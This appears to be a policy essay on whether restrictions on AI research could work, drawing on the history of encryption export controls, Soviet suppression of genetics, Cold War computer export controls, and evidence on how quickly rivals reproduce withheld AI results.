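The simplest way to break a code is to try every key. The number of possible keys is 2 multiplied by itself once for each bit:

40-bit keys: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

56-bit keys: 2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion

The extra 16 bits make the search about 65,000 times as long.

In summer 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same with a single $83,000 computer. It tested 830,000 keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years.

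DES used 56-bit keys. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, wanted to prove that these were also too short, and in July 1998 it broke DES with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build. According to EFF, the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. By then it had tried about a quarter of the possible keys. It could have tried every 56-bit key in nine and a half days and every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. EFF (1999) reported that in January 1999 the machine and volunteers' computers around the world together broke DES again in just under 23 hours.

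EFF's machine tested about 35,000 times as many keys per second per dollar as the MIT student's computer had two and a half years earlier. The comparison is rough because the two machines attacked different codes, but a gain of that size would take 30 years at the pace of Moore's law. Most of the gain came from custom chips that only tested DES keys. A limit can therefore go out of date much faster than general trends in chip prices suggest. Limits on AI that count ordinary chips could have the same problem if a company designed chips for one type of model.

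By the end of 1998 the government had raised the general export limit from 40 to 56 bits, but EFF had already shown that a small organisation could break a 56-bit key in days. Faster machines made any fixed limit steadily harder to defend. A limit on AI training would also become outdated as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

### What the export rules delayed

The people who ran the controls expected to delay strong encryption, not stop it forever. The National Research Council's report, based partly on talks with senior officials, lists delay as one of the controls' two main purposes. The other was to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually be able to read less of the world's traffic. Supporters argued in 1996 that the delay was working, because few businesses abroad used encryption and agencies could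 still read much of the traffic they intercepted.

The National Research Council agreed that the rules had done much to slow the use of cryptography worldwide. American companies made more than half of all sales of information technology, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. When American companies left strong encryption out of a word processor or browser, foreign users usually had no equivalent to buy. The 40-bit limit for mass-market software dated from 1992. A 56-bit limit began to replace it at the end of 1996, and limits on stronger encryption lasted until January 2000. Counting from 1992, the rules could have delayed the strongest encryption in these products by up to eight years, and 56-bit encryption by less.

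The rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where people could legally use any strength they liked. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in American shops but offered a weaker one for download, because foreigners could download it too. Far more Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the government deliberately used export rules to influence what companies sold at home, since most did not want to pay for two versions of a product.

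It is hard to say how much of the delay the rules caused. Few Americans used encryption either, and the National Research Council thought this was probably due partly to the rules and partly to a lack of interest in security. The rules also had little effect on some of the most important intelligence targets, because major powers used codes they had developed themselves, some of which were practically unbreakable.

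The rules also didn't stop foreign companies from making encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used methods stronger than DES, including some that Swiss and Canadian researchers had invented. The count doesn't show how many people used the products, and the survey was partly funded by a group called Americans for Computer Privacy. The National Research Council had found serious flaws in some foreign products, including one that accepted a single character as a key, but the Council had no reason to think that similar American products were safer on average.

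Some foreign companies benefited from the rules. Brokat, a German company, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years, it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue by then, so American companies had lost much more than encryption sales. Some American companies found legal ways around the rules. RSA Data Security, for example, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists who would develop new encryption software.

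The rules also left some American companies exposed to data theft. The National Research Council describes a break-in at a multinational company's office in China, where intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

The export rules delayed the use of known cryptographic methods but did not noticeably slow research into new ones. The delay offers some encouragement to supporters of AI restrictions, since a few large companies also dominate AI and rules on what they may sell could slow the spread of a new method. But stopping companies from developing more capable AI would require slowing the research too.

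AI methods should be easier to contain than encryption in one important way. Anyone with a copy of PGP could run it on a home computer, but a developer who obtains a secret AI method still needs enough chips to train a model. The National Research Council similarly noted that governments could control encryption hardware much like other munitions, while software crossed borders over telephone lines. If training a dangerous model ever required only a home computer, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, AI methods could spread as easily as PGP did.

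### Free speech and the Bernstein case

American law makes it hard for the government to ban publication in advance, a practice lawyers call prior restraint. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional when they restrained scientists outside government from disclosing their ideas about cryptography. The advice wasn't binding, and the State Department kept the rules.

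Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department had told him that he needed a licence. A federal judge ruled that source code, the text a programmer writes, is speech under the First Amendment, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed, two to one, in May 1999. But the full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before it did. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

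An American ban on publishing AI methods would very likely face the same challenge. The government might still win if it could convince a court that publication would cause a disaster. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had used public sources. The order ended when a newspaper published similar information. Pierce thought Congress could satisfy the First Amendment with a narrow law for reviewing cryptography papers, and saw the lack of mandatory court review as a central fault of the existing rules.

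The courts would probably be less hostile to a ban on certain experiments or large training runs, because it would restrict what people do rather than what they publish. Such a ban might still be open to challenge as too vague. The government can also attach conditions to its grants. In 1980 the National Science Foundation made one cryptographer agree to withhold for up to 60 days any results that might need classification, while officials reviewed them. Such conditions would not apply to the leading AI companies.

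### FREAK and Logjam

The export rules left security flaws that lasted long after 2000. To serve foreign customers, companies had built weak "export-grade" encryption into the software that protects websites, and many never removed it. In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) traces to the American export rules. An attacker who could intercept a connection could exploit bugs in many browsers to make a website use a 512-bit RSA key. The attacker could then break the key and read or change traffic between the browser and the website. Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) points out that the attacker did not need to break the key quickly, because generating new keys takes effort and web servers tended to reuse them.

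Researchers found a similar flaw, Logjam, later in 2015. It let an attacker force connections to use a 512-bit version of the method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. Adrian, Halderman and colleagues spent a week on calculations for one widely used set of numbers, after which they could break individual connections in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers shared a single set of numbers, an attacker could do the calculations once and reuse the results against most of them.

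The share of servers vulnerable to FREAK comes from scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), and the share vulnerable to Logjam from scans by Halderman, Heninger and colleagues.

| Servers scanned | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Secure websites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| Secure websites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | Not given |
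| Mail servers | Not given | 14.8% |

The websites of the NSA, the White House and the FBI's tip line were all vulnerable to the FREAK attack. Soon after researchers announced it, the share of trusted websites vulnerable to it fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. These figures measure the number of vulnerable servers, not the number of people harmed, and the attack worked only if the visitor's browser also had a bug. Website operators deserve part of the blame, since they could have turned off the weak encryption at any time after 2000.

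## Soviet controls on science and Western controls on the Soviet Union

American cryptographers could publish against the government's wishes, take the government to court or find another employer. Soviet scientists could rarely do any of these, because the state paid them, ran their journals and could send them to prison. The state banned genetics in 1948, and for decades it stopped scientists in every field from working freely with foreigners. Western governments also refused to sell the Soviet Union their best computers and the equipment for making them.

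### The 1948 ban on genetics

Soviet genetics was strong in the 1920s. Its best-known figure, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries and built up a huge seed collection for breeding better crops. His rival, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, rejected statistics, denied that genes existed, and taught that plants pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings. Lysenko rose by promising quick gains in harvests to a government that badly needed them, since millions of people had starved after Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, 2019). His main technique, chilling seeds before sowing, proved laborious and sometimes harmful, and he blamed the failures on enemies.

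The persecution of geneticists began long before the ban. Between 1936 and 1938, the authorities shot 12 of the 52 full members of the national agricultural academy on false charges. They arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. Despite these deaths, schools and universities went on teaching genetics, and biologists went on criticising Lysenko, until 1948.

The formal ban on genetics came at a meeting of the agricultural academy in August 1948. Stalin had reviewed Lysenko's speech in advance. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Lysenko then announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, so nobody could safely dispute it. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. The one who refused, Joseph Rapoport, could not return to science for ten years.

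Later that month, the minister for higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively fought Lysenko's doctrine and failed to teach it to students. Ministries closed departments and laboratories. Officials destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists had bred for experiments. In autumn 1948 alone, 127 teachers lost their jobs, including 66 professors. In all, several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from senior posts. Some killed themselves, including the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin and Konstantin Murashinskii, an expert on fungi whom officials had accused of fascism.

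### How some genetics survived

Some scientists continued their work by misdescribing their methods. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust disease, but he told the 1948 meeting that he had followed Lysenko's approach. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly promised to eliminate "reactionary" biology, and in return the government let him run the purge there himself. Fewer people lost their jobs at the Academy than in the universities.

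Party ideologists wanted every discipline to have its own Lysenko. They planned a similar meeting to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. In the early 1950s, Soviet newspapers called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, a pseudoscience, but the attacks had largely stopped by 1955. The armed forces needed computers for weapons research and air defence, and engineers had kept building them throughout the attacks. A government that wanted AI for its military would be tempted to make the same kind of exception to a research ban.

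The physicists then used their influence to help the biologists. In 1955, more than 300 scientists signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's control of biology. The signers included the future Nobel laureates Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy. In 1956 and 1957, physics institutes opened genetics laboratories, and the Academy of Sciences founded a genetics institute in Novosibirsk. Physics institutes were probably safe for geneticists because the government could not risk alienating the people who built its bombs.

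Lysenko remained the personal adviser on farming to Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, and criticising Lysenko was still risky. Genetics returned to the curriculum only after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964, so the ban lasted about 16 years in education and roughly eight in a few protected laboratories.

### How far Soviet genetics fell behind

The lag is hard to measure in years, but the dates give some idea of it. At the 1948 meeting, Rapoport said that biology was about to discover what genes are. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Britain five years later, and by the mid-1960s biologists in the West had deciphered most of the genetic code. The first Soviet genetics textbook since the ban appeared in 1963. Most Soviet biologists who trained between 1948 and 1963 learned Lysenko's doctrine instead of genetics, the fastest-moving part of their subject.

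Recovery was slow because Lysenko's followers still led the agricultural academy and many departments, where they trained new supporters. The official who chaired the 1948 meeting was the academy's president from 1965 to 1978. American stem cell research recovered much faster, but its scientists had never lost their jobs or had to teach a false theory.

Genetics worldwide advanced quickly during those 16 years, although one of its leading countries had dropped out. Losing the Soviet geneticists must have slowed the field somewhat, but other countries had enough researchers to make the main discoveries without them. The Soviet Union's allies followed the ban unevenly. Bulgaria and China persecuted geneticists, East Germany largely ignored Lysenko's theory, and Hungary began to criticise it in 1953. Soviet influence over these allies therefore did not guarantee that they would enforce the ban,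 which is a discouraging precedent for an AI treaty that depends on a few powerful governments to get others to comply.

### Isolation from foreign science

Soviet scientists whose fields were legal still had little contact with the rest of the world. They needed permission to publish anything, to travel to a conference and to read many foreign journals. Officials opened letters to and from abroad. When a Soviet professor received a letter from an American reader in the late 1940s, the secret police summoned him and nearly arrested him. The controls were harshest from the 1940s to the mid-1950s and loosest between 1955 and 1970, a period one Soviet mathematician remembered as a golden age for mathematics.

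A political campaign in 1936 had already led Soviet mathematicians to avoid foreign journals. The newspaper *Pravda* accused Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, of saving his best results for publication abroad. Stalin spared Luzin's life, but from then on Soviet mathematicians published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals, according to *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, by Borjas and Doran. The paper also cites a finding by Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin that publishers translated very few science books from the Soviet bloc into English. This mattered because Soviet scientists often put their most important results in books.

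American scientists sometimes overlooked Soviet findings even after they had been translated. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations had reported it in 1960 and 1961. Some of the separation between the two scientific communities was therefore due to language and inattention, and would have existed without Soviet controls.

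### What changed when the isolation ended

The opening of the Soviet Union around 1990 and its collapse in 1991 surprised almost everyone. Few mathematicians could have chosen their specialities in anticipation of these events, so economists could treat them as a natural experiment. They measured the effects of opening, which need not be the reverse of the effects of closing. After decades apart, Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects, so each side could teach the other things it could not have taught in the 1920s.

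Borjas and Doran used these different specialities to measure the effect on Americans. In the late 1980s, American mathematicians published about three times as many papers as Soviet ones, but the ratio of Soviet to American papers ranged from 1.4 in integral equations to 0.06 in statistics. They measured how closely the pre-1990 work of each of 29,392 American mathematicians matched the Soviet pattern, then compared the output of those with and without a close match, before and after 1992. Of 12,224 Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The emigrants were mostly very productive.

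The newcomers brought ideas that Americans had lacked. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had spent 20 years asking for help with a problem from everyone in America who might be able to give it. A Soviet visitor told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Citations to papers from before the Soviet collapse also rose, to about 40% above their previous trend, which is the clearest sign that isolation had hidden useful work.

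But Americans in the Soviet specialities published less. The estimated fall was 0.13 papers a year for someone whose work matched the Soviet pattern perfectly, compared with someone whose work had no correlation with it. That adds up to 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published in that period. The typical loss was smaller, since even among the ten most prolific Americans, the closest match had a correlation of 0.63.

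The losses were probably due to competition for jobs and journal space. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached an unprecedented 12% in 1991. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for those the Americans no longer produced, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. The number of university posts limited how many people could do mathematics, even when new ideas arrived. But a count of papers doesn't measure whether the mathematics got better.

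Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, looked at how mathematicians outside the Soviet Union worked together. They compared the three subfields of pure mathematics in which Soviet researchers had been strongest with the three in which they had been weakest, and left out every paper with a Soviet author. The average number of authors on a paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the first group and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the second. The difference-in-differences is therefore:

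(1.78 − 1.34) − (1.55 − 1.26) = 0.15 authors per paper

After allowing for differences between subfields and years, the study estimates the extra growth at 8%. Its explanation is that each mathematician now had more to learn, so people specialised more and needed partners who knew the rest. Few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, but the same growth appeared in Japanese journals, so competition for jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The result is less certain when the study compares more subfields, and it is not statistically significant when the study ranks all 33.

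The gap in team size took about eight years to become statistically clear. Decades of unfamiliar results had become available almost at once, but mathematicians absorbed them gradually. The end of the restriction brought no sudden jump, and neither did the end of the stem cell limits or the boycott of German science.

### Why Soviet mathematics and physics stayed strong

Soviet mathematics flourished despite its isolation. Agrawal and colleagues cite the historian Loren Graham, who thought that mathematics attracted the country's best minds because it was far from politics, prestigious and better paid than many other jobs. Secrecy rules also did less harm to pure theory than to work with practical uses. The nuclear programme protected physics.

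The Soviet Union was also large enough to train its own experts. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school at Moscow State University that drew talented students for four decades, and one of them, Vladimir Arnold, founded a new branch of geometry. Soviet work remained weak into the 1980s in fields that had no such teacher, such as algebraic geometry. The First World War did more harm to American biochemists because so much of the best work in their field was German.

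Soviet mathematicians did worst in fields where they needed equipment or sensitive data. They published little in computer science, partly because the Soviet Union spent less than the United States on fields that required machines. They also avoided statistics. Lawrence Shepp, an American mathematician who had known Soviet colleagues since the 1960s, told Borjas and Doran that money had little to do with this, and that working with real figures about the country was politically dangerous.

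### Western export controls and Soviet computers

From about 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, which listed goods, including advanced computers, that members would not freely sell to communist countries. The Soviet Union bought, copied and stole what it could. In the late 1960s, it joined with its East European allies to build a family of computers called Ryad, modelled on the IBM 360, a very successful American series that entered production in 1964–65. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) calls the result effectively a reverse engineering of the IBM machine.

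The Soviet Union copied IBM computers to save time and money and to give its users access to the large stock of IBM programs. This worked only partly. CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* reported that the Ryad project was at least three years behind schedule. According to CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the first prototypes appeared in 1971, and in the mid-1970s the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers. An East German model ran an unmodified IBM operating system without trouble, but Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet model.

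The gap did not close. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the American lead by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |

These figures understate the gap because they ignore quality and quantity. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Small volumes also slowed the improvement of Soviet chips, since American manufacturers found many of their production faults by making chips in very large numbers.

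It is hard to say how much of this lag CoCom caused. Another CIA report found that the controls had so far denied the Soviet Union the technology for mass-producing integrated circuits, which it "desperately" needed. But the nine reasons the CIA gave in 1985 for the lag were all domestic. Central planning left factories short of parts, and managers had little to gain from taking risks. Secrecy led engineers to unknowingly duplicate one another's work. Some officials worried that computers would help opponents of the regime.

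One factory shows how little the Soviet Union could produce with imported equipment alone. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete plant in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, to make computer memory that used magnetically coated wire. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA attributed the shortfall to poor Soviet metals. The Japanese firm had by then stopped making that kind of memory.

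The CIA judged in 1980 that IBM's technical documents, some public and some confidential, had been more useful to the Ryad designers than the IBM computers they acquired and took apart. Supporters of research restrictions could fairly cite this as evidence that controlling information matters even when a rival lacks good factories. But many of the useful documents were openly available, partly because customers needed them, and a secrecy rule strict enough to cover them would have hurt IBM's business.

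In 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, but that ordinary factories and the East European allies were going without. In a chip shortage, a government could similarly keep one AI project going by giving it most of the country's chips while the rest of the economy fell behind, unless the project needed more chips than the whole country had.

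### The American debate over open science

If Soviet engineers gained so much from Western information, the United States could try to publish less of it. Pressure to do so grew after a Defense Department advisory report in 1976, and by 1982 it had affected the San Diego optics conference. The National Academy of Sciences had meanwhile formed a panel on the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University.

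A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, much of it useful to its armed forces, but that very little of this came from universities and open publication. The panel worried more about know-how that visiting scientists picked up by working in American laboratories for long periods. It also argued that controls would slow American science and industry, and preferred "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead through faster progress.

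The Corson report recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met all four of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, and basic discoveries soon led to applications.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near future.
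- The United States was the only source, or any other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For the few projects that met all four criteria but did not need classification, the panel accepted mild limits. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from the project and ask to see manuscripts 60 days in advance, but it could not order changes. The panel also asked officials to specify which technologies mattered. The Pentagon's list of critical technologies then ran to about 700 pages, too long to guide anyone.

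President Reagan largely accepted the argument for openness. His directive NSDD-189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), set a policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify the research, and to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned of a loophole. The directive does leave existing laws in force, which would include those behind the export rules.

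NSDD-189 would protect little of the most important AI research, because it defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and excludes research that companies keep to themselves. The Corson report's conditions would probably not justify restricting AI research at universities. AI moves quickly and has military uses, but the United States is not the only source, since Chinese companies are close behind.

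Corson's panel wanted to keep the United States ahead of a rival, so any control that slowed American science partly defeated its purpose. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly everywhere would count that slowdown as a success. For that person, the useful evidence in the report is about whether controls can work. The panel did not expect them to protect sensitive information for long against a determined government with many other ways to get it.

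### Why some controls worked and others did not

Soviet mathematics fared better than Soviet computing largely because it depended less on equipment. A mathematician with a good teacher could do outstanding work behind closed borders, but a computer designer also needed pure metals, precise machines and factories with enough practice to make reliable chips. AI research is closer to computing in this respect, so isolation would probably do the most damage to AI researchers who were also short of hardware.

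The genetics ban needed no control on equipment, because the state was the only employer. A geneticist who lost a university post could not move to a private company or raise money from donors the way American stem cell scientists did. AI researchers have many possible employers, so a ban would have to bind all of them to have the same effect.

Ideology made the ban stricter and extended it beyond genetics. Officials expected biologists to teach Lysenko's theory, not just to stop opposing it. In 1950, further meetings condemned leading work in physiology, cell biology and microbiology. Scientists who might have resisted knew what had happened to Vavilov. One biologist later recalled that people feared betraying their friends under torture more than they feared for themselves.

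To copy this method, a democracy would have to take away the courts, newspapers and independent employers that let people challenge a bad policy, and it would then no longer be a democracy. The Soviet Union punished people even for describing the ban afterwards. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of Lysenko's rise and fall that circulated underground and then appeared in English. The authorities put him in a psychiatric hospital and later exiled him, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

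Supporters of AI research bans propose ordinary criminal laws, with trials and appeals, and nothing like Stalin's methods. Scher guesses that such laws would shrink frontier AI research by 90% or more. Soviet genetics may have shrunk that much, but only after executions, mass dismissals and a state monopoly on scientific jobs. Without those measures, much of a cut that large would probably have to come from chip controls.

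## How fast AI results are reproduced when methods are withheld

A publication ban is much milder than the Soviet suppression of genetics because it leaves AI researchers in their jobs and only stops them from telling outsiders what they find. It delays other developers only until they copy a discovery or make it independently, as academics did with public-key cryptography.

The evidence from AI seems contradictory. Researchers often fail to reproduce machine-learning results even with the paper to work from, which suggests that a withheld method would take a long time to reproduce. Yet rivals have matched several of the field's most important results within months, without knowing exactly how the original developer got them.

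### Why published papers are hard to reproduce

To reproduce a paper, an independent team repeats the experiment and checks whether it gets a consistent result. This can go wrong for several reasons:

- **Missing code.** Prose leaves many steps of a method ambiguous, and the authors' program would settle them.
- **Tuning.** Developers choose settings such as the learning rate before training starts. They may try hundreds of combinations, and a team that doesn't know the winning one has to search again.
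- **Data leakage.** If test questions slip into the training data, the published score is too high and an honest repeat falls short of it.
- **Random seeds.** Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same program can differ. A change of chip or software version can also shift the result.
- **Compute.** A team with fewer chips may test only a small version of the method, which may not show the effect.

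*What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) divides the tacit knowledge that papers leave out into three kinds. The first is details found in the code of related papers that the work built on. The second is habits shared across the field, such as standard ways of preparing data. The third comes only from running the program and learning to tell from its training logs whether it is working. An experienced rival already has much of the shared know-how, but needs compute to run the experiments that provide the third kind.

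Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, about 64%. In a later test of 22 papers, Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of the 15 that shared data alone.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, applied Gundersen's two success rates, 86% and 33%, to papers from five leading AI conferences. By 2024, 64% of experimental papers shared code and used open data, and another 27% used open data without sharing code:

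0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014, so AI research has probably become much easier to reproduce. But nobody reran these papers, and the estimate depends on success rates from just 22 of them.

In 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv organised a much larger test, a challenge to check the main claims of papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people using AI coding agents examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. They contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

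Some of these failures probably happened because the claim was wrong, and more detail would not have made a false result reproducible. Low success rates therefore overstate how well secrecy would protect a method that works.

### How well AI agents reproduce papers

AI agents can now rerun other people's code almost perfectly. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 100% on a corrected version of the test and the next four scored 97.4%. It also reports a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, in which an agent's help cut the time people needed by more than half.

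PaperBench is harder because the agent must reproduce 20 papers from scratch without seeing the original code. When OpenAI introduced it in 2025, the best agent scored 21%. An easier version grades the agent's code but doesn't check whether running it gives the paper's results. On that version, Alibaba's AI team, Qwen, reported scores in August 2026 of 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. These scores show that agents have become very good at turning a description into a program, but not how often they can reproduce a paper's results.

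In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how much withholding materials hinders a rival. They chose 100 papers from a 2025 conference, picked one number from each for an AI agent to reproduce, and then sorted the papers by what their authors had released.

| What the agent had besides the paper | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
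| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

The four agents in this study were not the strongest available, so the best models would presumably do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of compute wasn't the main obstacle. The most common mistake was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents also got close much more often than they succeeded. When the best-performing agent had code and data but no trained model, it reached at least a partial result on 67% of the papers.

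*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) cites similar evidence that agents are good at the engineering but struggle with many scientific parts of the work. It argues that they struggle because a paper "lossily compresses the research that led to a discovery", so they have to explore to fill in what is missing. A publication ban would withhold the paper as well as the code, leaving agents even more to fill in.

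### How quickly rivals matched secret results

The best-known cases of developers matching a withheld AI result all started before 2025.

| Result | What the developer withheld | First close match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, February 2019 | The largest trained model and the training data | Brown University researchers, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-3, OpenAI, May 2020 | The trained model and the data | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022, the first of this size that outside researchers could obtain | About 2 years |
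| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind, November 2020 | Most details of the method, at first | A small academic team, mid-2021 | About 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI, September 2024 | The method and the model's full reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and o1 was the first reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI explained the basic methods behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, so only AlphaFold 2 and o1 are good tests of keeping a method secret.

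GPT-3 took the longest to reproduce, though its method was largely public. It was mostly a much larger GPT-2, and few organisations could afford to train a model that big. Companies in China, South Korea and Israel announced models of similar size in 2021, about a year after GPT-3, but did not release the trained models. Scale therefore delayed imitators longer than secrecy did in the other two cases.

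The lag behind o1 is harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho points out that several developers followed o1 with reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and its very rough guess for o1 is ten times as much. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that no open model had caught up with o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, even 11 months after o1's first release. So rivals had a working reasoning model in four months but took much longer to match all of o1's abilities.

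The table also leaves out any secret that nobody has matched, because outsiders may not know that it exists.

### Why a result can be hard to reproduce and easy to match

A rival can match o1 with any method that produces a model that reasons about as well. This is a much looser test than reproducing a paper, which requires getting a particular number with a particular method. Nobody would call R1 a failed reproduction because its scores differed slightly from o1's.

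Knowing that something works also saves a lot of searching. Before o1 came out in September 2024, a lab could not be sure that long training on reasoning problems would work. Afterward, it could move researchers onto the problem with some confidence. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that runners found the four-minute barrier easier to break once one of them had done it.

Important results also attract many attempts, whereas most papers attract few or none. If each team has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n independent teams succeeds is

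1 − (1 − p)^n

If each team's chance of success, p, is 15%, the best rate in the RECLAIM study without the authors' code, the chance that at least one team succeeds is 80% with ten teams and 96% with 20. The true chances would be lower because real teams tend to get stuck on the same missing detail. But one success can end the secret for everyone. DeepSeek published both a paper about R1 and the trained model, so developers who had failed to work out o1's method no longer needed to.

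Staff take know-how with them when they change jobs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind within 48 hours of each other. Fortune (2026) reported that some well-known researchers who had left the lab in recent months had joined its chief rivals. A ban on publishing would not stop know-how from spreading this way unless it also restricted where researchers could work or what they could tell a new employer.

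Distillation lets a developer copy much of what a model can do without learning how its maker built it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs. According to Ho, about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. He thinks distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold. A publication ban wouldn't affect this as long as companies could still sell access to their models.

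So it matters a great deal whether a ban hides only the method or also the fact that somebody has succeeded. The lag was seven months for AlphaFold 2 and four months for o1, and in both cases everybody knew the result was possible. Academics took years to rediscover public-key cryptography, partly because GCHQ had given no hint that it existed. Grace suggested that a journal could announce an AI result and withhold the details, but this would tell rivals that the result is possible, which is one of the most useful clues. Hiding the result completely would probably delay them longer, but a company can't sell a product it has to keep secret.

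### What still protects a lead

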